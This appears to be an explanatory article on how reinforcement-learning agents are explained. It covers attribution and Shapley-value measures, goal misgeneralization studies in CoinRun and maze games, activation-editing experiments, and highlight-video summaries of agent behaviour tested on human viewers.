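| Selected cues | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
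|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {x₃} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {x₁, x₃} | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

"It dodged because of the missile" does better than "it dodged because of its low health" on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The missile contributes more than the health bar, but removing it changes nothing because the alarm light is a backup. The measures still disagree when the explanation includes two cues. Missile and health do best on sufficiency because together they are enough for the full score, but missile and alarm do best on comprehensiveness because removing both lowers the score most.

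Infidelity can even rank the same two explanations differently depending on how many cues the tester removes at a time. For example, one explanation might give the three cues credits of (0, 0, 0.4) and another (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If the tester removes one cue at a time, the first predicts every fall exactly and has an infidelity of 0, against 0.06 for the second. If the tester removes two at a time, the first fails to predict the large fall when both missile and alarm are removed, and its infidelity is 0.12. The second still has an infidelity of 0.06, which is now the better score.

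Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict over the same decision. They construct a model with four features and a score of 20, then compare three explanations of that score. Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The explanation with a perfect infidelity of 0 ranks last on the other two measures, and keeping only its top two features lowers the model's score by 19.

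They trace such conflicts to three choices. The first is which comparisons to make, such as whether to keep the selected features or remove them. The second is what counts as agreement. Sufficiency rewards a small fall in the output, comprehensiveness a large one, and infidelity a fall of the size predicted. The third is how to combine the results. Infidelity averages the squared errors, whereas a measure called faithfulness correlation checks only whether larger credits go with larger falls. Doubling every credit would therefore leave the correlation unchanged but could make the infidelity much worse.

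### Screens the agent has never seen

The dodging example assumes that the agent treats a removed cue as an absent one. A real network may not, because a screen with the missile and the alarm blacked out can be as unlike its training screens as a blurred Atari frame. Suppose the score for "dodge" on that screen is 0.9 instead of 0.4. The sufficiency of {x₃} then improves from 0.6 to 0.1, and the health bar scores better than the missile on both measures, even though the agent plays the actual game exactly as before.

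Removing features takes away information and also makes the input unfamiliar to the agent, so a fall in the score may come from either change. The insertion test has the same problem because it starts from a screen with nothing recognizable on it. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a fully covered screen than to the original.

Their Q-value results also show signs of this. They divided each Q-value by the one for the full screen, so every curve ends at 1. An average of 3.08 implies that the agent typically valued partly covered screens well above the full one. The agent may be working properly, since a map that ranks the promising parts of the screen first will leave the threatening parts covered for longest. But the agent probably never saw a screen with only the promising parts during training.

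Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, encounter the problem when dividing the credit for an agent's action among the things it observes. Shapley values are a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. If players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining. In their example, a parliament has two parties with 49 seats each and a third with 2, and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties can pass it, so each party gets a third of the credit. In the dodging example the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The missile gets 0.3 because it adds 0.6 if it joins before the alarm and nothing if it joins after.

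Shapley values are the only division that meets certain conditions of fairness, such as that the credits add up to the whole result and that a player who never changes anything gets none. These conditions don't determine what the agent would do if some features were missing, and somebody has to decide that first. Beechey and colleagues consider several options:

- Retraining the agent without those features produces a different agent, which may not act as the original would have.
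- A special value that stands for "unknown" means nothing to an agent that didn't learn it in training.
- Filling the gaps with values from other states can create combinations that are impossible in the environment, and they argue that the resulting changes in behaviour are uninterpretable.
- Averaging the agent's actions over the real states that match the known features avoids impossible inputs, and is the option they prefer.

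This last option can give credit to a cue the policy ignores. In the room with two doors, the agent follows the mat and ignores the lamp. Suppose both cues are on the left, so the agent goes left. Its chance of going left is 0.5 when neither cue's position is known and 1 when both are, so the cues share 0.5 of credit. If the gaps are filled from other rooms, the mat gets 0.5 and the lamp gets 0. That is correct, but it relies on rooms where the lamp and the mat are on opposite sides, which never occurred in training. If the average covers only real rooms, each cue gets 0.25, because the agent goes left in every real room with the lamp on the left. The credits then show which cues are informative about the action, but they can't distinguish the cue the policy uses from one that merely accompanies it.

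Beechey and colleagues acknowledge this effect but reply that completely unused features are rare, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. Even if they are right, a barely used feature could get half the credit.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. A Minesweeper board of 16 squares has 65,536 combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate what the agent does on average given only some of the features, so the agent itself never has to respond to an altered input. But the explanation is only as good as the second network's estimates.

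### The action, the estimate and the return

Even with an agreed way of removing features, it is ambiguous which features mattered to an agent, because the answer depends on what is being explained. Beechey and colleagues separate three possibilities: the action, the agent's estimate of its return, and the return it actually achieves. In their example, a car passes two junctions on the way to its destination. A sign at each junction gives a direction and a distance. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The car turns right and then left. At the first junction, a left turn would have led to an equally short route, but at the second, a wrong turn would take the car off the map and end the trip.

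Both pieces of information on a sign get the same credit, because either is enough to tell the two junctions apart:

| What the credit is for | Direction and distance at the first junction, each | Direction and distance at the second junction, each |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Return achieved | 0 | +2.5 |

The first sign makes the car turn right, so it gets credit for the action. It also lowers the estimate from 8.5, the average over the two junctions, to 8, because it shows that the car is still far away. It contributes nothing to the return, since both turns work equally well. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn the wrong way half the time and average a return of 4 instead of 9. Beechey and colleagues calculate this by hiding the sign only at the junction being explained and letting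 the car see normally everywhere else.

A feature can get credit for the return but none for the agent's estimate of it. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Its estimate is zero in every position, so no square gets any credit for the estimate. But when two of the opponent's marks force the agent to block, those marks get the most credit for the return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example of the reverse, in which an agent on a small grid should always go north. In one square, the agent's north–south position gets a credit of −0.5 for the Q-value of going north, although knowing that position changes neither its action nor its return. The paper criticizes earlier researchers who applied Shapley values to value functions without working out what the results meant.

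Scoring a map on Q-values therefore mostly tests how well it explains the agent's estimate of the return, while scoring it on advantages comes closer to testing how well it explains the action. Neither version of the insertion test measures the effect on the actual return, because the agent doesn't keep playing from the altered screen. Agrawal and colleagues' test of robot policies came closer to doing so, because the robot had to finish its task with the patches missing.

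### Bad measures or different questions?

This disagreement could mean that the measures are unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues quote an earlier verdict that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Similarly, if two thermometers in the same bath differed by thirty degrees, we would conclude that at least one was faulty, not that they were measuring different aspects of warmth.

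Shanklin and colleagues defend the other reading. They argue that a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depends on those features or that those features are enough to produce it, and one can be true when the other is false. The dodging example supports their argument. Its formula is fully known and the two measures still rank the explanations differently, so more accurate measurement couldn't remove the conflict.

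The right claim can also depend on what the explanation is for. American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons mentions the missed payments and the inquiries. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for the score, but it gives the applicant poor advice, because correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the entry for credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

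This second reading is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and for Q-values and advantages, but less so for the colour of the covering. Someone who asks what a Ms. Pac-Man agent relied on isn't asking about black patches or random pixels. Huber and colleagues offer a partial defence of black covering. The game's background is black, so covering an object in black deletes it and tests whether its presence matters. This defence doesn't apply to random pixels, and Huber and colleagues concede that sensitivity to the covering's colour might be a flaw in current methods. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the question or a source of error, but for the Atari results it seems better described as a source of error.

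It is less clear how often the measures conflict in practice. Shanklin and colleagues proved that reversals are possible, but they used a model built for the purpose, and their case study was about credit decisions, not agents. Huber and colleagues found large reversals in real agents, but only for variants of one test on four small networks.

The second reading is also easy to abuse. A researcher could score a map on eight measures and then choose the question of interest to match the measure on which it did best. Writing down the claim before computing any scores would be safer. Testing the claim "the agent would not have dodged without the missile" requires removing the missile, and in the example that claim fails. But a mismatch between claim and measure can't explain why random maps sometimes score as well as real ones. A random map contains no information about the agent, so in those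 cases either the real maps were no better than noise or the test couldn't tell the difference.

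## CoinRun and the maze: does the agent seek the object it was rewarded for?

Covering parts of a screen can show that an agent's output depends on a coin, but not that the agent is trying to reach it. The agent may only use the coin as a landmark or a sign that things are going well. The video game CoinRun is useful for studying this difference because one group of researchers explained an agent's inner workings in unusual detail, and another group then moved the coin.

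### Good news and bad news

A CoinRun player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies, lava and spinning buzzsaws. The only reward is for collecting the coin at the far end, which finishes the level. The game generates its levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing moves. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues trained a small neural network on the game for about two billion steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. The network received one 64 × 64 image at a time and had no memory.

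The network had a policy, which gave a probability to each of nine actions, and a critic. Because the reward was a fixed bonus for the coin, the critic's value was in effect an estimate of the chance of finishing the level, discounted slightly for delay. Hilton and colleagues wanted to know which objects raised or lowered it. They gave credit to the activations of a hidden layer instead of to pixels, using a method called integrated gradients:

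credit for an activation = its size × the average slope of the value with respect to it, as the whole layer grows from zero to its actual activations

Averaging the slope gives credit to signals that raised the value but no longer change it. Suppose the value rises by one unit for each unit of a coin signal but levels off once the signal reaches 1, and the signal is now 2. The slope there is zero, so a plain gradient would give the coin no credit. As the signal goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly what the signal added to the value.

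The layer's 32 channels, each a grid covering the screen, were too much to read. Hilton and colleagues therefore used non-negative matrix factorization to find a few combinations of channels that accounted for most of the credit across a few thousand frames. They named each combination, or feature, by looking at the image patches where it responded most strongly. Some clearly responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Positive credit meant "good news" and negative credit "bad news".

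The network's value estimate usually rose when it detected a coin. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin. An observer would naturally conclude from this that the agent was seeking coins.

### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues checked their labels by editing the network's weights. Each feature corresponds to a direction v among the 32 channels. They changed the next layer so that it received each set of activations a with that direction taken out:

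a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v

They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
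| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made the agent fail on buzzsaws about 34 times as often and did no measurable harm elsewhere. So the feature with that label did help the agent avoid buzzsaws, and did little else. (The other edit also raised failures on enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round.)

But the network also had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Making them invisible to the unedited agent caused failures on 32.20% of levels, so the edit did only about 39% as much damage as hiding the buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure but couldn't get much past 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

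This is much better evidence than a heatmap. It also shows that features found through the critic can matter to the policy, which is unsurprising because the two shared every layer but the last. However, both edits concerned hazards, and neither changed the coin feature.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a deeper network on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they tested the network that Hilton's group had published, it did the same unless it happened to run into the coin.

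The coin may still have had a slight effect, since the agent missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated an agent would miss an invisible coin. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

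An agent that misses the coin might just be incompetent, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to tell whether it is pursuing a goal. They compare the average probability of the agent's route among agents pursuing various goals with its average probability among "devices", which follow fixed rules about what is directly in front of them. On a small grid, a route that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. A route that wandered at random until it hit a memorized path had a probability of 0.07. Both routes were scripted, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

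Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler check on their mice, which trained with the cheese usually in a corner. When a mouse failed to find cheese placed elsewhere, the researchers scored the same policy on whether it reached the corner. The scores suggested that the mice could still navigate well but were heading for the wrong place.

### The critic and the policy come apart

An agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which by letting the agent pass through the wall. It ran straight through in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, so the policy's behaviour fits moving right. However, the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, which fits a goal of reaching it.

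They also compared the critic's value for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

The critic's estimates help decide which actions to reinforce during training, but the agent doesn't use them when it acts, so the policy and the critic can disagree. There is also a proof that value estimates don't determine which outcomes an agent intends. A critic only has to predict reward, so it can rely on any sign of progress. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports a similar test in Crafter, a game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Editing one part of the agent's observation at a time showed that the critic's estimates depended heavily on the inventory, which indicates how far the episode has progressed.

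Hilton and colleagues' attribution had shown that their critic responded to coins in levels where the coin was always at the end. A reader who infers from this that the policy seeks coins has to assume that the policy follows the critic and that both would respond the same way to a coin elsewhere. Moving the coin refuted that inference but not the attribution. The comparison of 950 images used a different network, so Hilton's critic may well have relied on the coin.

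Hilton and colleagues had noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. In their example, the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. Attribution could correctly report whichever split the network used. But as in the example of the lamp and the mat, a reader could not learn from either split where the agent goes when the coin and the wall are far apart.

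Koch, Langosco and colleagues also applied Hilton's tools to levels with a moved coin. The coin generally no longer got positive credit, and there was no single coin feature any more. Coins appeared in several features, some of them mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, and Hilton's reply gave good reasons to agree:

- They had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure the credit. The original coin feature might still have earned some credit there, but too little for the method to select it.
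- If its credit did fall, the feature might have responded less to a misplaced coin, or the critic might have given the same response less weight.
- Hilton's network had trained on the original CoinRun, which displays the agent's speed as two grey squares in a corner of the screen. The altered levels came from a later version without the squares, so the coin's position wasn't the only unfamiliar thing.

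Choosing the features on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed would have been a better test. None of this supports the idea that the agent was seeking the coin, and Hilton agreed that "trying to get to the end of the level" best described the agent's behavior.

### Does variety make a network readable?

Hilton and colleagues could find readable features in only one layer, the one that located objects, and only after training on many game levels. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects but not their appearance. This led to their diversity hypothesis, that enough variety in training at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, is necessary and usually sufficient for a network to develop readable features at that level. They argue that variety is necessary because a network that can memorize its game levels doesn't need a general buzzsaw detector. They expect it to be sufficient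 often but not always, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

To test it, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated each agent's features without seeing how many levels it had trained on. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
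| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings are unreliable. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable, while the other rated only 8.75% interpretable. Hilton and colleagues admit that the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on from how smoothly the value rose, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

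Another problem with the ratings is that they partly measure plausibility. Features scored better if their credit "made sense", which meant, for instance, that background objects shouldn't matter. A network that really did rely on the background would get a low score even if its features were perfectly clear.

Even if the hypothesis is right, readable features can mislead. CoinRun varied the positions of the buzzsaws, and the edit confirmed what the buzzsaw feature did. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the network didn't have to distinguish "coin" from "end of level" during training, and people could still label the resulting feature "coin".

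In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) studied networks that learned to predict CoinRun's reward from moments of play, rather than to play the game. Their predictions were accurate on ordinary test data. But Filan was able to adjust pixels to produce random-looking images for which the networks predicted rewards above 1,000, although a coin is worth 10. Standard interpretability tools showed that the networks didn't represent the relevant features adequately, but didn't make clear what they were computing instead. This may fit the caveat about usefulness, since predicting the reward probably takes less understanding of the game than playing it.

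### A mouse with more than one goal

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. One agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

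In another maze, a mouse trained with cheese always in the top-right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the path to it diverged from the path to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others, it passed the turn towards the cheese and headed for the corner, and occasionally it went to neither.

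They then tried to predict which mazes would lead it to the cheese, using logistic regression. This turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, here using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Predictions based on the distances were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors.

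Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. This fits the mouse's behavior better than any single goal. Seeking the cheese doesn't explain the mazes where the mouse walks past it, and seeking the corner doesn't explain most of the others. The mouse's choice isn't random either, because the maze's layout helps predict it. But we can't tell from the statistics whether the network switches between two goals or always weighs them against each other, with nearby cheese counting for more.

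They also argue that seeing cheese close by activates the pursuit of it, because the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. For a mouse taking the best route, only the number of steps would matter. The evidence for this is thinner, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy by only 0.7 points, and its estimated effect was zero in three of 13 networks with different training regions and reversed in one.

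### Editing the cheese signal

About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. By looking at pictures of the activations, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that lit up where the cheese was. A channel can track something that the policy never uses, so they tested the 11 by swapping activations between mazes:

1. Run the network on maze A and note its most likely action at the fork.
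2. Run it on maze B and save the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again with the saved activations in place of the originals, and see whether the most likely action changes.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels affect behaviour largely through the cheese's position, but not entirely.

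A stricter test gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed action probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place, so about 70% of the effect remained when the cheese's position hadn't changed. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The average is a rough measure because it includes the many squares where the choice of goal makes little difference.

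Changing just one activation out of 32,768, by setting a single point in channel 55 to +5.5, often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even with the real cheese elsewhere. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to a target, which gives a typical probability per step rather than the chance of arriving. On 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. Putting real cheese at the target drew the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese, much as Hilton's had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The mouse was harder to steer to places far from its usual path to the corner.

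These channels may represent a goal, as Mini and colleagues describe them, or just where the cheese is. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese present. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Adding it didn't make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. The edits therefore seem to change what the mouse sees more than how strongly it seeks the cheese. They do show that the signal influences the mouse's choice, which a picture of the activations could not. Researchers have since made similar edits to the internal plans of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

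Agents may develop dedicated channels only in mazes with one target. In a follow-up, researchers at the University of Cape Town trained an agent on Heist, a maze game in which it collects blue, green and red keys in that order before reaching a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. In a test maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze.

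That is impressive control, but it isn't clear that the agent normally chooses its targets this way. A uniform shift puts the whole layer in a state that may never occur in ordinary play. Setting activations to zero in part of the maze reliably kept the agent out of that part. This change is less drastic, because zero is within the activations' normal range. Most of the results come from a single saved version of one small network.

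### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes are mostly not arbitrary. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them on one object and then another. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, 100 times per pair. By giving each object a score and assuming that the agent prefers the higher-scoring one, they correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs they had held back.

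Goals from early training also persisted. To explain this, Brown and Young built a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until its score reaches a fixed level. Here is a simplified version, in which all features are equally easy to learn and the level is 4:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
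| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on red rings | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At the start of the second stage, a red ring already scores 2 for being red, so training adds only 2 more points, split between red and ring. At the end, a red cross scores 5 and a red ring scores 4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agent would choose the cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only rings.

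In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The model describes 298 agents with 57 fitted parameters. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. The order of training mattered less than the example suggests, since a version that left out the order did nearly as well.

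The model predicts what an agent will prefer without identifying the computation that produces the preference. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one training algorithm, and their finding that shape usually matters more than colour may not hold in other mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal only in colour, 89% of the time.

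## Highlight videos: how the choice of episodes shapes what people believe

Most people who want to know how an agent behaves will watch it play rather than study its network. But an agent may act for thousands of steps, most of them dull, so somebody has to choose what to show. The clips are easy to trust because they are genuine recordings. Viewers must still guess what the agent does in situations the clips leave out, and the choice of clips affects that guess. For example, someone who had watched only ordinary levels of CoinRun would have wrongly expected the agent to go for the coin wherever it was.

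### Picking the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people the moments when a wrong move would cost the agent most. A self-driving car's choice of street may hardly affect when it arrives, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the video should include the exit. They define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

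The algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, works like this, with the settings from their experiments:

1. Let the trained agent play 50 games and compute I(s) at each step.
2. Keep a list of the five most important states so far. If a new state scores higher than the lowest on the list, it takes that state's place.
3. For each state on the list, save a clip of 40 consecutive steps that runs on for 10 steps after the state itself.
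4. After adding a state, wait 50 steps before considering another, so that the clips don't overlap.

The most important moments in a game are often alike, so all five clips may show the same kind of narrow escape. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar one on the list, and replaces it if the new state is more important. This way, a less important moment of a different kind can stay on the list. These videos are still a standard benchmark. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, compares them with text summaries written by a language model.

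### Two robots with the same video

Suppose two delivery robots can go left or right at each step, and each robot's video has room for two clips.

| Situation | A's Q-values (left, right) | A's gap | A goes | B's Q-values (left, right) | B's gap | B goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs on the right | 9, 1 | 8 | left | 10, 1 | 9 | left |
| Person on the left | 2, 8 | 6 | right | 1, 8 | 7 | right |
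| Fork in a corridor | 7, 6 | 1 | left | 5, 7 | 2 | right |
| Empty lobby | 6, 5 | 1 | left | 6, 8 | 2 | right |
| Loading bay | 8, 6 | 2 | left | 6, 7 | 1 | right |

Both videos show the stairs and the person, and the two robots act the same way in both situations. A viewer would take them for the same robot, although they act differently in the other three situations, which may fill nearly the whole working day. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) points out that this can easily happen with two good agents, because they may agree on which moments matter most and what to do in them.

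The formula also doesn't account for habits. It measures how many points the agent would lose by making one wrong move and then returning to its usual policy. If turning right in fact loses robot B one point each time, 200 such turns lose far more than the 9 points at stake on the stairs, yet none of them would appear in the video. Viewers instead see a series of near-disasters and can't tell how rare they are. Amir and Amir accept that a summary should convey how likely each situation is, so that people don't give a single event too much weight.

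Another problem is that the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. If a Pac-Man agent hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous, its moves may all have similar Q-values when a ghost is close, so the moment it blunders will get a low score. Poor agents are the ones whose mistakes a viewer most needs to see, but Amir and Amir concede that these agents may fail to recognize the states that people would consider important.

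The lowest Q-value can be particularly unreliable. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used an Atari version of the game with nine actions, some of which their agents hardly ever chose. The estimates for those actions could be arbitrarily low, so the researchers subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead. But this can underrate a state where two good moves are interchangeable, as "left" and "up-left" are in many states. If both escape a ghost and have a Q-value of 10, while the other seven moves have −5, the original formula gives an importance of 15 and the new one gives 0.

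### What viewers learned from the clips

Despite these problems, the videos help people with some tasks. Amir and Amir made videos of three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched pairs of agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with highlights than with the first five clips of the agent's play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, highlights again worked better than random clips, and the diversity rule helped with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

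The opening clips were especially misleading when viewers compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. Viewers' comments suggest that the best agent looked reckless because it took risks early in the game. So showing an agent's play from the beginning can also bias viewers' judgments.

Viewers' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the first experiment, people were better at telling the 400-game agent from the 2,000-game agent after watching highlights than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short video is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

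Huber and colleagues asked a harder question, which was whether viewers could work out an agent's strategy. One of their agents trained on the ordinary game score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 extra points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and then chose the better player from each pair. Some participants saw highlights and others random clips, with or without saliency maps laid over them:

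| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for naming objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | no | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Highlights significantly helped people name objects, with or without maps, but significantly helped them choose an agent only when there were no maps. Maps had no significant effect on either task. With maps, people who saw random clips chose the better agent somewhat more often (p = 0.062), and people who saw highlights described the strategies somewhat more accurately (p = 0.088), but neither difference was significant. The score for naming objects halved when random clips came with maps, but the researchers tested only for improvements.

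Most participants didn't mention the maps when justifying their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its map lit up many parts of the screen, because the agent seemed to be considering more information. In fact, the agent hadn't yet learned which information was important.

The answer key for this study calls for some caution. Two of the researchers who had helped train the agents decided in advance which objects were correct. For the power-pill agent, participants gained a point for naming the power pills or Pac-Man and lost one for naming anything else. This is reasonable if the agent pursues what it was rewarded for, but not every agent does, as the CoinRun example shows.

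Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, checked their agents' priorities more carefully. They noticed that a Pac-Man agent may concentrate on ordinary pills, even though each is worth the least, because the maze contains so many of them. They therefore watched several full games and examined the Q-values before asking participants about the agents' priorities. They also trained their agents to estimate a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, such as pills, ghosts and dying, and to act on the sum. Showing people these separate values helped them identify an agent's priorities more than highlights did. Adding highlights helped when two agents' priorities differed only slightly.

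### Showing where two agents disagree

Two separate videos are a poor way to compare agents like the delivery robots. In Amitai and Amir's alternative, DISAGREEMENTS, one agent plays while the program checks at each step which action the other would take. When the two actions differ, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps, so the video can show both continuations side by side. The program then returns to following the first agent. Later the agents swap roles, because the leading agent determines which situations come up.

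Some disagreements don't matter. Two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place, even if each car's Q-values rate the other's choice as terrible. Amitai and Amir therefore rank each disagreement by where it leads:

importance = |value of the last state the first agent reaches − value of the last state the second agent reaches|

The method calculates a state's value by rescaling both agents' estimates to run from 0 to 1 and adding them. A disagreement ranks highly if one agent ends up in a state that both agents value highly and the other ends up in a state that neither does.

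In a study with 74 people, the three agents played Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. In all three comparisons, people who saw the disagreement videos picked the better agent more often than those who saw separate highlights. The highlights group seems to have struggled partly because of a single clip in which the best agent hopped between logs, which several viewers saw as indecisive. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence.

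The results were less clear when 45 people had to identify the habits of simulated cars. Disagreement videos did significantly better in one of two comparisons, but mostly by luck. One car had been trained to keep its distance from others, and all its highlights happened to show it in the bottom lane, where the other car earned its reward. Chance also hurt the disagreement videos. In some clips, a car trained to keep clear of the vehicle in front had no vehicle in front of it, so it sped along and appeared to ignore distance. Such coincidences can easily happen when a summary has only five clips.

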